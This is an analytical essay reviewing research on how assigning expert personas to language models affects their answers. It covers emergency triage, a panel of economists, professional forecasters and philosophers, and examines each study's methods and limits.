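Free-form answers leave much more room for an expert manner than exam questions do. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers out of five without being shown which prompt had produced them. In one condition, software picked the most suitable role for each question.

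| Quality graded | No role | Generic expert | Role picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The averages barely differ because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. The picked roles did slightly better than no role when users wanted advice, and worse when they wanted an explanation. Because the test used one small answering model and one judge, it is hard to tell how much of the extra "depth" was better reasoning rather than specialist vocabulary.

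Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran a stronger version of this test on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, wrote a matching version of each without the role, and added instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of sentences. With the role, strict compliance with those instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Depth of expert content rose by nearly 20 points in the Qwen models and 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed in Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain in depth remained after correcting for length. Three human graders agreed with the judge model about as well as they agreed with one another.

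The best evidence that a role can change the substance of an answer includes a case in which a user wanted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The plain prompt produced a generic recipe. Adding "as a data scientist" produced methods for handling rare cases and a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can make a brain injury worse. The grade for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2. But the warning about fluids is something an intensive-care doctor would know, and the prompt had named a data scientist. The role may have prompted the model to say more of what it could already say, whichever profession was named.

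Role prompts increased unsupported details in a study by Ji and colleagues, apparently by making answers longer, since the increase disappeared after they adjusted for length. They sorted 321 role-conditioned answers from the largest Qwen model that contained such details. About a third of the failures were statistics, and a quarter were named people, institutions or similar details. Even if length explains the increase, an unsupported statistic breaks the rules of every field that a persona prompt might name, and it also makes the answer sound more expert.

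### Doctors in the wrong clinic

In medicine, assigning models a role has clearly changed their decisions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical language models the role of an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, or no role. The models sorted patients into those who should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The patients came from two sets, one of 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and one of 201 routine cases. The medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency set and lowered it by about 10 on the routine set.

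A simple shift in the threshold for calling something an emergency could produce this pattern. Suppose there are only two options, a share p of patients need emergency care, and a role makes the model send an extra share d of patients there without regard to need. Of those extra patients, p are now sorted correctly and 1 − p wrongly, so

change in accuracy = d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1)

If d is 0.2, accuracy rises by 16 points when 90% of patients need emergency care and falls by 16 points when only 10% do, though in both cases the model is no better or worse at telling patients apart. The study's other figures fit this account. Medical roles raised the share of cases that models labelled as emergencies by up to 21 points, and shifted the models' errors towards sending people to emergency care unnecessarily.

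Here a role did change an evidentiary norm, the amount of evidence needed to call an ambulance. An emergency physician's low threshold makes sense for patients who have already come to an emergency department. The models also applied it to patients for whom it made no sense, which a competent physician would be less likely to do. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a family doctor's role, which would show whether models can also raise the threshold. They did test "bold" and "cautious" physicians. In one model, the cautious physician labelled more cases as emergencies than the bold one (72% against 69%), but in another it labelled fewer.

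Three clinicians also compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced them. They mostly preferred the medical roles' answers on safety. They reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning.

### Reporting a view and holding one

Another difficulty is that "You are an economist. Do tariffs raise prices?" could be a request for what economists believe or for the model's own judgment by an economist's standards. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, built a benchmark around a similar distinction. They put 104 questions to eight models in five wordings. One asked what mainstream expert opinion holds, and another asked for the model's personal position. Two judge models then labelled each sentence as a report, a stance or filler, which gives

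stance density = stance sentences ÷ (stance sentences + reporting sentences)

Every model's stance density rose when it was asked for its own position, by between 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.55 for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. Asking the model to map the range of opinions suppressed stance as much as asking about experts did, so the suppression doesn't depend on mentioning experts. Under a neutral wording, most models took positions in 27% to 48% of the counted sentences but hardly ever wrote "I think" or "in my view". Liu and Ren conclude that vocabulary and stance differ, and that a phrase-based benchmark would miss much of the stance.

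The benchmark had no human labels to check the judges against. It also doesn't score whether experts actually hold the opinions reported as theirs, and a model's assumptions about those opinions can be wrong.

A model's caution can also change without a similar change in its judgment. In one experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems answered research questions after being given four related papers. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic lowered the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%, but the rate at which the systems separately judged the questions to be still open fell only from 97% to 91%. A simulated reviewer's "more research is needed" may therefore be a poor guide to how strong that reviewer would judge the evidence to be.

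### Why a role might change tone more than standards

Researchers worried about caricature before they tested many expert roles. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined a caricature as a simulation that can be told apart from the model's default answer and that exaggerates what makes the persona distinctive. To measure the first part, they trained a classifier to separate the persona's answers from answers by an unspecified "person". For the second, they turned texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and drew an axis from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. With c as the average similarity of a set of answers to that axis,

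exaggeration = (c of the simulation − c of the topic alone) ÷ (c of the persona alone − c of the topic alone)

A score of 0 means the answers resemble anyone's answers on the topic, and 1 means they resemble the persona's answers on no particular topic. For example, when GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary person discussing computers and electronics, the answers centred on identity. Simulations of political and marginalized groups were most prone to caricature, as were simulations on broad, uncontroversial topics.

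This measure of exaggeration is hard to apply to experts. An epidemiologist asked about the infusion pump should use epidemiological terms, but the measure could count them as exaggeration. A clearer sign of exaggeration would be a simulated epidemiologist who criticizes a large, well-run randomized trial for confounding, which random assignment has already addressed.

One possible reason a role produces an expert's manner without the standards is that published text shows conclusions more than the doubts behind them. The physicists who ignored the paper on detector design never published their reasons, so a model could learn the field's verdicts without learning what led to them. This explanation is conjecture for expert roles, and it can't be complete, because models also drop doubts that are stated in the text they are given.

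Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Many summaries turned a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or a description into a recommendation. For full medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such broad claims as summaries experts wrote for other doctors. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a simple request. The Claude models showed no significant tendency to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. They also did not assign the models roles, but they note that giving a model the role of a domain expert might change the result.

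There is better evidence that tuning rewards an expert manner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of human raters with those of reward models, which score answers during training, and of language models used as judges. The comparison used pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon. On jargon and on vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and favoured both features more than people did. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one.

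That experiment tested the effect of the reward, but the experimenters never trained a model on corrected rewards and then asked it to play an epidemiologist. The explanation also fits only some of the facts. A reward for vagueness should make simulated experts vague, but Ji and colleagues found them overly specific.

Researchers have tested more directly whether a label calls up its usual associations, mostly with labels other than professions. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5 answered no when asked directly whether physical disability affects mathematical ability. In the role of a physically disabled person, it responded that it could not answer mathematics questions because of the disability. Its scores on 24 reasoning tasks averaged 33% lower in that role than in the role of an able-bodied person. The Wharton team's results for toddler and out-of-field expert personas fit the same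 explanation.

Associations can also make a model play a role more faithfully. In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake asked GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images, to name objects in pictures. Human birdwatchers tend to write "robin" where others write "bird", but they still call a collie a dog. GPT-4V named birds more specifically and dogs less specifically in the role of a bird expert than it did by default. Another model, LLaVA, showed no shift towards specific names. GPT-4V therefore matched a real habit of experts in naming things, which is different from matching their standards of evidence.

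Hu and colleagues instead suggest that accuracy drops because a role pushes the model to follow instructions rather than recall facts. They found that models trained more heavily to follow role prompts lost more accuracy and improved more at refusing harmful requests. This fits their explanation, but they did not look inside the models for the mechanism.

### A test of standards

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, which have fixed answers. The results are good evidence that assigning an expert role adds no knowledge, but weak evidence about standards, because a role might change which studies the model relies on without changing its score. A role that faithfully simulated experts could even lower accuracy if it reproduced their mistakes.

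Researchers could test standards properly by giving a model a crossed set of cases, like the earlier set of polished and clumsy papers, with and without the expert role. For the infusion pump, they could write versions of the report in which the hospital did or did not assign pumps at random and a second engineer did or did not reproduce the failure, then ask the model whether each version justifies a safety warning. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each feature adds to the share of reports that pass.

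| Who judges | Random assignment | Reproduced failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real epidemiologists | 50 | 10 |
| Real security engineers | 5 | 60 |
| Model with no role | 30 | 30 |
| Model as epidemiologist, if only the tone changes | 30 | 30 |
| Model as epidemiologist, if the standards change | 48 | 12 |

The quantity of interest is

effect of the role on a standard = effect of the feature with the role − effect of the feature without it

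The change is zero for both features in the fourth row, even if the model's explanations sound expert. In the last row, it is +18 for random assignment and −18 for the reproduced failure, which brings the model close to the real epidemiologists. Giving the model a meaningless role, such as a name or a favourite colour, would show how much of any change comes from simply adding a sentence to the prompt.

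*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) already used parts of this design. It held the inputs fixed in tasks such as checking claims, varied the prompts, and measured both the models' answers and the evidence they selected. Changing the prompt changed which evidence the models selected. Running the same comparison with prompts that assign different professions, and having a panel of real experts judge the same cases, would come close to the test described here.

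A prompt that spells out the standard without naming a profession would also be a useful addition, because written rules can have a stronger effect than roles. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes a system for assessing political statements in which one model plays a charitable advocate, under a separate rule that fact-checks always take precedence. When the fact-check had refuted a statement, the rule suppressed the advocate's charity. If a written list of epidemiologists' criteria moved the model's weighting towards theirs and the word "epidemiologist" did not, the model would be able to apply the standard, but the label would be a poor way of asking for it.

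## Reproducing economists' judgments

Economics offers an unusually good test of simulated experts, because the University of Chicago has published the votes of a panel of leading economists since 2011. Each member reads a proposition about a topic such as trade, taxes or banking and chooses strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or no opinion. Members also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with this record, using 885 propositions and 45,983 answers from 179 economists.

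The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They gave every model the same prompt, with instructions to answer as an expert academic economist and provide a vote, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence score. They set the models' randomness to zero and did not turn on extended reasoning, though two of the DeepSeek models reason at length by default.

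The table gives results for eight of the models. A match means the model chose the panel's modal answer, and a near match means its answer was within one step of that. Calibration error is the expected calibration error, with a match counted as a correct answer.

| Respondent | Match | Near match | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 0.206 |
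| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 80.4% | 0.192 |
| Grok 4 | 59.0% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 0.187 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 0.101 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 72.7% | 0.212 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 84.1% | 0.391 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | not given | 57.8% | 0.218 |

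The models matched the economists' modal answer 45% to 65% of the time, while the economists themselves matched it only 52.4% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did better than the economists, even though each economist's own vote helps decide which answer is modal. But as with the oncologists' consensus, typical answers score best on this measure. This shows that the models are good at finding the majority view, which is a narrower skill than judging economic evidence.

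The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of their answers, compared with 13.1% for economists, and nearly all of those answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the tuning that makes models neutral, but they tested no untuned models. Part of the explanation may be simpler: with randomness set to zero, a model gives only its most likely answer. If it predicts that 45% of economists would agree and 25% would strongly agree, it will answer "agree" every time. That would not explain the models' answers on propositions where "strongly agree" was the economists' most common vote.

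### Divided panels and recent questions

The models did worse on recent propositions. Gürdal and Torul found that the models' average distance from the modal answer grew by about 0.007 scale points a year. This weak trend shrank by 74% and lost its statistical significance once they accounted for how divided and how uncertain the economists were. A one-point rise in the standard deviation of the economists' votes was associated with 0.43 more points of error.

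The paper concludes that models fail on contested questions, where the training text gives no unified signal. But the most common answer is harder for anyone to match when economists are divided. Two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the least divided third of the propositions and only 31.2% of the time on the most divided third. If the models' agreement with the most common answer fell more steeply than an individual economist's on the same propositions, that would be stronger evidence about their reasoning, but the paper does not compare the two.

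How often a model answers "uncertain" is more revealing, because that answer depends on a standard for how much evidence is enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 chose it more often as the economists' disagreement grew. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever chose it, however divided the panel was. Sonnet may only have recognized controversial topics, but even that is closer to the economists' practice than almost always picking a side, as Grok did.

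Gürdal and Torul also tested whether models had memorized the published results. A model that relies on memory should do worse on polls published after its training data ends, so they estimated

jump = expected error just after the cutoff − expected error just before it

They used a window of a year and a half on each side. They tested two older models, since only older models had enough later polls. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 points (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 0.053 (p = 0.664). The Gemini result is weak evidence of memorization, since the usual correction for two tests would require a p-value below 0.025. The Haiku result is too imprecise to rule memorization out. Neither result is good evidence of how newer models behave.

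### Confident dissenters

The models' average reported confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul describe several models as severely miscalibrated, but 13 of the 15 had a lower calibration error than the economists. They attribute this to the models being well calibrated on settled propositions, which dominate the average, and badly calibrated on contested ones. In some groups of contested propositions, fewer than 40% of the models' votes matched, but their confidence stayed high.

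Both findings depend on treating the most common answer as correct. An economist who reports a confidence of 9 in a minority opinion is sure about the economics, and may well know that most colleagues disagree. The data include many such economists, since the most confident ones matched the majority less often than the moderately confident ones did. The calculation counts them all as miscalibrated, including those who are right. It therefore gives little reason to think that the models' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy than economists' confidence is to theirs.

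Some of the models' confidence scores are poor however they are interpreted. Grok 4.1 averaged 84% confidence but matched the panel 45% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence differed by only 0.01 points out of 10 between answers that matched the panel and answers that did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, lowering its confidence by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each one-point rise in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, compared with 0.7 points for Grok 4.1.

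### Fifteen models, nearly one opinion

The paper's strongest evidence is that the models agree with one another much more than economists do. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the propositions, and two economists to 39.1%. On the most divided third of the propositions, models agreed 61.0% of the time and economists 31.2%, so obvious answers don't fully explain the models' agreement. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company (69.2% against 70.8%).

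Since the models hardly used one of the five answers, some of their extra agreement is due to chance. If respondents answered at random in the overall proportions Gürdal and Torul report, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.46 for the models and 0.16 for the economists, which is still a large gap.

Polling several companies' models therefore yields a much narrower range of views than the number of models suggests. The result is weaker evidence about silicon sampling, because no model was asked to answer as a particular economist. Fifteen simulations of "an expert academic economist" would be expected to differ less than 179 people with their own training and research.

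### Semantic similarity rating

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' reasons carried more conviction than their votes. To measure it they adapted semantic similarity rating (SSR), a method that Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, developed for the personal-care surveys mentioned earlier. Models asked directly how likely they were to buy a product mostly answered 3 out of 5. Maier and colleagues instead let the model reply in words and had software convert the words into a rating:

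1. Write a reference statement for each point on the scale, such as "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for 5.
2. Use an embedding model to turn the reply and the reference statements into vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the reply and each reference statement. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Turn the five similarities into five shares that add up to 100%.

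For the last step, Maier and colleagues subtracted the lowest similarity from all five and scaled the results. Gürdal and Torul used a different formula:

p(k) = exp(s(k) ÷ T) ÷ sum over the five points j of exp(s(j) ÷ T)

Here s(k) is the similarity to the statement for point k, and T controls how sharply the formula favours the closest statement. With T set to 0.01, the result is very sensitive to small differences in similarity. Suppose a model's reason has a similarity of 0.74 to "strongly agree", 0.73 to "agree", 0.71 to "disagree" and 0.70 to the other two. The formula assigns 69% to "strongly agree" and 25% to "agree". Raising the similarity to "agree" from 0.73 to 0.75 would change those shares to 26% and 71%.

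Applied to the models' reasons, the method gives a very different picture from their votes:

| Answer | Economists' votes | Models' votes | Models' reasons, by SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |

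Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that the models reason with conviction and then suppress it when they vote. But the last column is close to the 20% per answer that a method unable to tell the five answers apart would produce. Moving 7.4 percentage points would make the split exactly even. The votes SSR derived from the reasons matched the economists' modal answer 28.5% to 38.3% of the time, well below the rate for the models' actual votes but above the 20% expected from guessing.

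Text embeddings are weak at the distinctions SSR needs here. Maier and colleagues noticed that "very unlikely" and "very likely" to buy have similar vectors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a long sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added and 0.98 to a negated version. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders still handle negation and hedging poorly, and hedging is most of the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

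Vera Pichardo (2026) tested a version of SSR more directly in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, using 69 short survey answers with known ratings. With the embedding model that Gürdal and Torul used, it recovered 77% of the ratings exactly, while language models that rated the answers directly recovered 83% and 87%. In one set-up, adding the question's text to every reference statement made the statements more alike, which lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. Gürdal and Torul's version may have the same weakness, because they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five justifications for each proposition, and these would naturally share much of their vocabulary.

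Most of the polarization therefore seems more likely to come from noise in the embeddings than from hidden conviction. Noise could also explain the paper's finding that confidence had no significant relation to SSR's measure of ambiguity in the reasoning in 12 of the 15 models. A good test would be to run SSR on the economists' own comments. If comments from people who voted "agree" also came out as "strongly agree" a quarter of the time, the apparent conviction would be an artifact of the method.

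### Whose economics?

Economists sometimes divide their profession into a market-oriented "freshwater" school, associated with Chicago, and a more interventionist "saltwater" school on the coasts. Gürdal and Torul report that most models matched Nobel laureates and freshwater economists slightly more often than they matched other panel members voting on the same proposition. The five models they examined most closely matched laureates 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points more often, and freshwater economists 1.6 to 3.8 points more often.

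These premiums are hard to interpret. Most of the models also matched saltwater economists more often than economists at other institutions, and the freshwater premium was larger in only 10 of the 15. The regressions cover all 45,983 answers, of which about 8,200 appear to be "no opinion". An abstention cannot match a model's vote, so a group of economists who abstained less would show a premium even if the models agreed equally often with the opinions each group gave.

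The paper also reports that the models' reasoning leans the opposite way from their votes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications for every proposition in the role of the economists Daron Acemoglu, John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez, then used embeddings to turn the justifications into votes. On the 346 propositions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly differed, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu, the saltwater economist. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models combine saltwater reasoning with freshwater votes.

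The paper does not compare the simulated economists with the real ones, although Acemoglu and Saez have both voted on the Chicago panel. Until someone makes that comparison, the result shows only that most models' reasons resemble Claude's idea of Acemoglu more than Claude's idea of Cochrane, as measured by a noisy method. A sounder comparison in the paper's appendix uses real votes. For eight of the 15 models, Raj Chetty's voting record correlated best with the model's, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.74.

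### Is the agreement an illusion?

Gürdal and Torul conclude that language models often only appear to replicate expert judgment, and that this appearance comes from dense training data rather than genuine economic reasoning. But they did not measure how much training text covered each proposition, and their only direct evidence of memorization is the jump in Gemini 1.5 Pro's error. Models that reasoned competently towards the majority view would also have trouble with contested propositions and agree with one another.

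The claim that models reason like economists has no better support. The study used a single prompt, which called each proposition an "IGM poll question", after the panel's former name. A model could reasonably have taken that as a request to predict the panel's verdict, which depends more on knowing what economists think than on understanding economics. Most of the models also answered without the extended reasoning that users now often turn on.

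The study does not vary the facts of a case. Researchers could, for example, ask models and economists whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, both in general and in a town with one dominant employer, where standard theory allows it to increase employment. A model that had only memorized the profession's usual answer would give that answer to both questions.

### Simulated forecasters

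With forecasts, researchers can measure accuracy separately from agreement with experts, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Medeiros (2026), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing*, advises economists to treat a model's output as a prediction, a measurement or a simulation, since each has different requirements. A prediction should be close to the outcome, while a simulation of forecasters should be close to what they would forecast, including their mistakes.

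Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, simulated a quarterly survey of about 40 US forecasters run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They looked up the real participants' education, employers and careers and had GPT-4o mini answer as each of them, for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt supplied the economic data available at the time and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. In their framework,

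human forecast = f(x, z) + Δ

where x is public data, z is knowledge that is hard to record, such as intuition, and Δ is the forecaster's own error. An accurate model should leave Δ out and a faithful one should reproduce it. In the years when US interest rates were close to zero, for instance, the human forecasters kept predicting that rates would rise within a year. The simulated ones predicted no rise until rates actually began to go up in 2015. They were closer to the truth and worse imitations of the panel.

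Over the whole period, the median simulated forecast was often more accurate than the human median. Four quarters ahead, it missed the unemployment rate by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 0.94 for the human median, and it was also closer on real GDP. It was worse on the number of jobs, with an average miss of 2.3 million compared with 1.9 million. Some of its wins, such as the one on the GDP price index, mean little. Both panels missed that index, which averaged 92, by about 22 points even for the current quarter, which suggests that the forecasts and the outcomes used different base years.

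The greater worry is data leakage. GPT-4o mini's training data ran to October 2023, so it probably covered nearly every outcome the model was asked to forecast. Hansen and colleagues told the model to ignore later information, but such instructions are unreliable. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) found that models simulating consumers' expectations occasionally mentioned later events even under strict instructions about the date.

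To test whether the model was remembering rather than forecasting, Hansen and colleagues also asked it to recall the true figures. In their 2025 presentation, recall errors were on average 16 times as large as the errors in forecasting the current quarter. Recall was 38 times worse than forecasting for real GDP, but about equally good for unemployment and consumer price inflation, and slightly better for the three-month Treasury bill rate. For the last three series, the test cannot rule out that the model was remembering.

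Forecasts for 2024 don't settle the matter, even though they fall after the model's training data. For eight of the 22 series, the simulated panel's average error for the current quarter was 0.00, which no real forecaster could achieve, so the data in the prompt probably contained the answers. One quarter ahead, where this was less of a problem, the human median was more accurate on 15 of the 22 series. Four quarters are too few to prove that the humans were better, but the results don't support the claim that the model was.

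Removing the personal details from the prompt made little difference. Removing the recent data and then the panel's past forecasts as well made the error for current real GDP more than seven times as large. Hansen and colleagues credit much of the model's accuracy to the past forecasts of the human panel it was supposed to beat, though they never removed those forecasts while leaving the recent data in.

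Hansen and colleagues say in a summary of the work that the simulated panel replicates the spread of the human forecasts, but the detailed figures are mixed. One quarter ahead, the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts was 0.57 points higher than that of the human forecasts for consumer price inflation and 0.15 points lower for unemployment. For housing starts, which averaged 1.3 million, it was more than 57 million higher, apparently because some simulated forecasters answered in the wrong units, so the larger spread there isn't evidence of realistic disagreement.

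*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) measured disagreement within each round of a similar survey by the European Central Bank. It gave GPT-4o 2,368 economic personas and compared the model's forecasts with those of the bank's panel of nearly 60 forecasters. The model and the panel were similarly accurate, including on surveys from 2024 and 2025 that came after the model's training data. Removing the personas did not measurably change the model's accuracy. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the inflation forecasts in percentage points.

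| Forecast period | Simulated forecasters | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Two years ahead | 0.039 | 0.255 |
| Long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |

In a typical round, at least half of the 2,368 personas gave exactly the same inflation forecast. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, likewise found that simulated households and experts were more alike than real ones, even when given different prior expectations and knowledge, though some of the main differences between groups remained. Central banks treat disagreement among forecasters as one sign of how uncertain the outlook is, and if they relied on a simulated panel like Iadisernia and Camassa's, the outlook would appear almost certain.

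## Reproducing disagreement among philosophers and physicists

Members of a field generally know which questions its standards of evidence settle and which they leave open. Almost all philosophers accept that other people have minds, but they are deeply divided over the arguments for God's existence. They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some treat an intuition about an imagined case as support for a theory, while others distrust such intuitions. A simulated philosopher who presents an open question as settled therefore misrepresents the field's standards, even when giving the most popular answer among philosophers.

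A simulation can match a panel's average opinion exactly while missing the disagreement within it. Suppose half of a panel rates its agreement with a claim at 10 out of 100 and the other half at 90, while every simulated member answers 50. Both averages are 50, but the real panel is split between two strongly held views, while the simulated members all appear undecided.

Agreement among simulated experts also looks like stronger evidence than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes this point about language models used as judges, which tend to share errors. A standard statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If n opinions have errors with an average correlation of r,

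equivalent number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten simulated experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

### 277 simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models preserve disagreement among philosophers. They collected the answers and public profiles of 277 respondents to the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their positions on 100 questions. They turned each profile into a prompt telling the model that it was a professional philosopher at a certain institution and listing where and when the person earned a PhD, up to five areas of specialization and up to eight areas of interest. The model then answered a survey question by choosing from options such as "Accept: physicalism" (roughly, the view that the mind is physical) or "Lean against: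 physicalism". Shi and Haupt tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open-weight models and a fine-tuned version of one of these, all with randomness set to zero.

They scored "reject" as 0, "lean against" as 0.25, "agnostic" as 0.5, "lean toward" as 0.75 and "accept" as 1. The measure of disagreement on each question was the variance:

variance = average of (answer − mean answer)²

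The variance of the answers to a question is zero when everyone agrees and 0.25 when half accept and half reject. Shi and Haupt found an average variance of 0.071 for the real philosophers and between 0.020 and 0.040 for the models. The philosophers' answers therefore typically differed from the mean by about 0.27 (the square root of the variance), slightly more than one step on the scale, and the models' answers by 0.14 to 0.20. In a draft of the paper that scored some questions differently, the variance was 0.062 for the philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 for the models. The size of the gap depends on the scoring, but every model's answers varied less than the philosophers' in both versions.

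Some of this narrowing comes from the set-up. Two philosophers with the same training and specialisms can disagree, but a model run without randomness should give the same answers for identical profiles. It can therefore reproduce only disagreement that the profiles predict, and philosophers' profiles predict most of their views poorly. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of adding randomness to future work. The real philosophers also answered only 19% of the questions, mostly in their own areas. They may hold firmer views there, which could raise the human variance.

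### What philosophers of biology think about personal identity

Shi and Haupt also found that models overestimate how much a philosopher's specialism determines their views. They measured

specialist effect = share of specialists who hold a view − share of other philosophers who hold it

One example is the question of what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, you remain the same person as long as you remain the same living organism. The psychological view instead requires continuity of memory, character and other mental features. The table shows specialist effects in percentage points.

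| Specialism and view | The 277 philosophers | Full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of biology, biological view of identity | +11.4 | not significant | +43 |
| Philosophy of biology, psychological view of identity | +4.1 | not given | −65.7 |
| Ancient philosophy, Aristotelian view of practical reason | +1.9 | +26 | +68.9 |

The +43 is an average over four models. In GPT-5.1, the correlation between specializing in philosophy of biology and holding the biological view was 0.93, so almost all the simulated specialists held the view and almost none of the other simulated philosophers did. The most likely explanation is the similarity between "biology" in the specialty's name and "biological" in the view's name. The models similarly linked specialists in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic.

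The figure of +11.4 is unreliable because it comes from fewer than five specialists. One person changing their mind would move it by at least 20 points, and its lack of statistical significance shows very little. The full survey is better evidence that the models exaggerate. It also shows that specialists in ancient philosophy do favour the Aristotelian view, though less than the models predict, so the project's web page is wrong to list that effect as spurious. Some strong stereotypes are accurate. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in philosophy of religion endorsed theism, about 61 points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced a strong link between the specialism and theism.

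Setting randomness to zero could also inflate these effects. If a model estimated that 55% of specialists and 45% of other philosophers held a view, it would assign the view to every specialist and nobody else, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each answer instead of its single replies.

The draft described specialist effects as partly driving the loss of disagreement, while the published abstract describes the two only as associated. The weaker wording is better because exaggerating the difference between specialists and everyone else would, by itself, increase the variance of the whole panel, even though it makes specialists agree more with one another.

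### Which views go together

Among the real philosophers, physicalism correlates at about 0.52 with atheism and about 0.62 with naturalism, which is roughly the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Shi and Haupt calculated such correlations for every pair of questions, then checked whether the pairs that correlated strongly among philosophers also correlated strongly in the simulations. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5.1 scored below the older GPT-4o.

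They also used principal component analysis, a method for finding the combinations of questions on which respondents differ most. The top six combinations accounted for 22.4% of the variation among human philosophers and 28% to 34% among simulated ones. The top combination for humans mixed questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it consisted mainly of questions about consciousness, and Claude's also included arguments for theism. Shi and Haupt conclude that models group questions by surface topic and rely on associations between words instead of coherent philosophical reasoning.

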